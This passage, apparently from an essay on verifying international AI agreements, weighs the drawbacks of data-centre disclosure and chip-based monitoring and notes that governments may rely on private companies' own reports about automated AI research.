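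Each method also has a drawback. A list of data centres that helps inspectors also helps anyone choosing targets. Mueller notes that openness can reduce suspicion while making an attack easier. Chip-based checks would need hardware that both sides trusted, and a government would have good reason to suspect a monitoring device designed by its rival.

Governments may also know less about what their own side is doing than Nicholas II's ministers did. Private companies now lead much of AI development, so an official who assures a rival that nobody is automating AI research may be relying on what those companies chose to report. A government could therefore make a false declaration in good faith, unless it first had the power to inspect its own companies.
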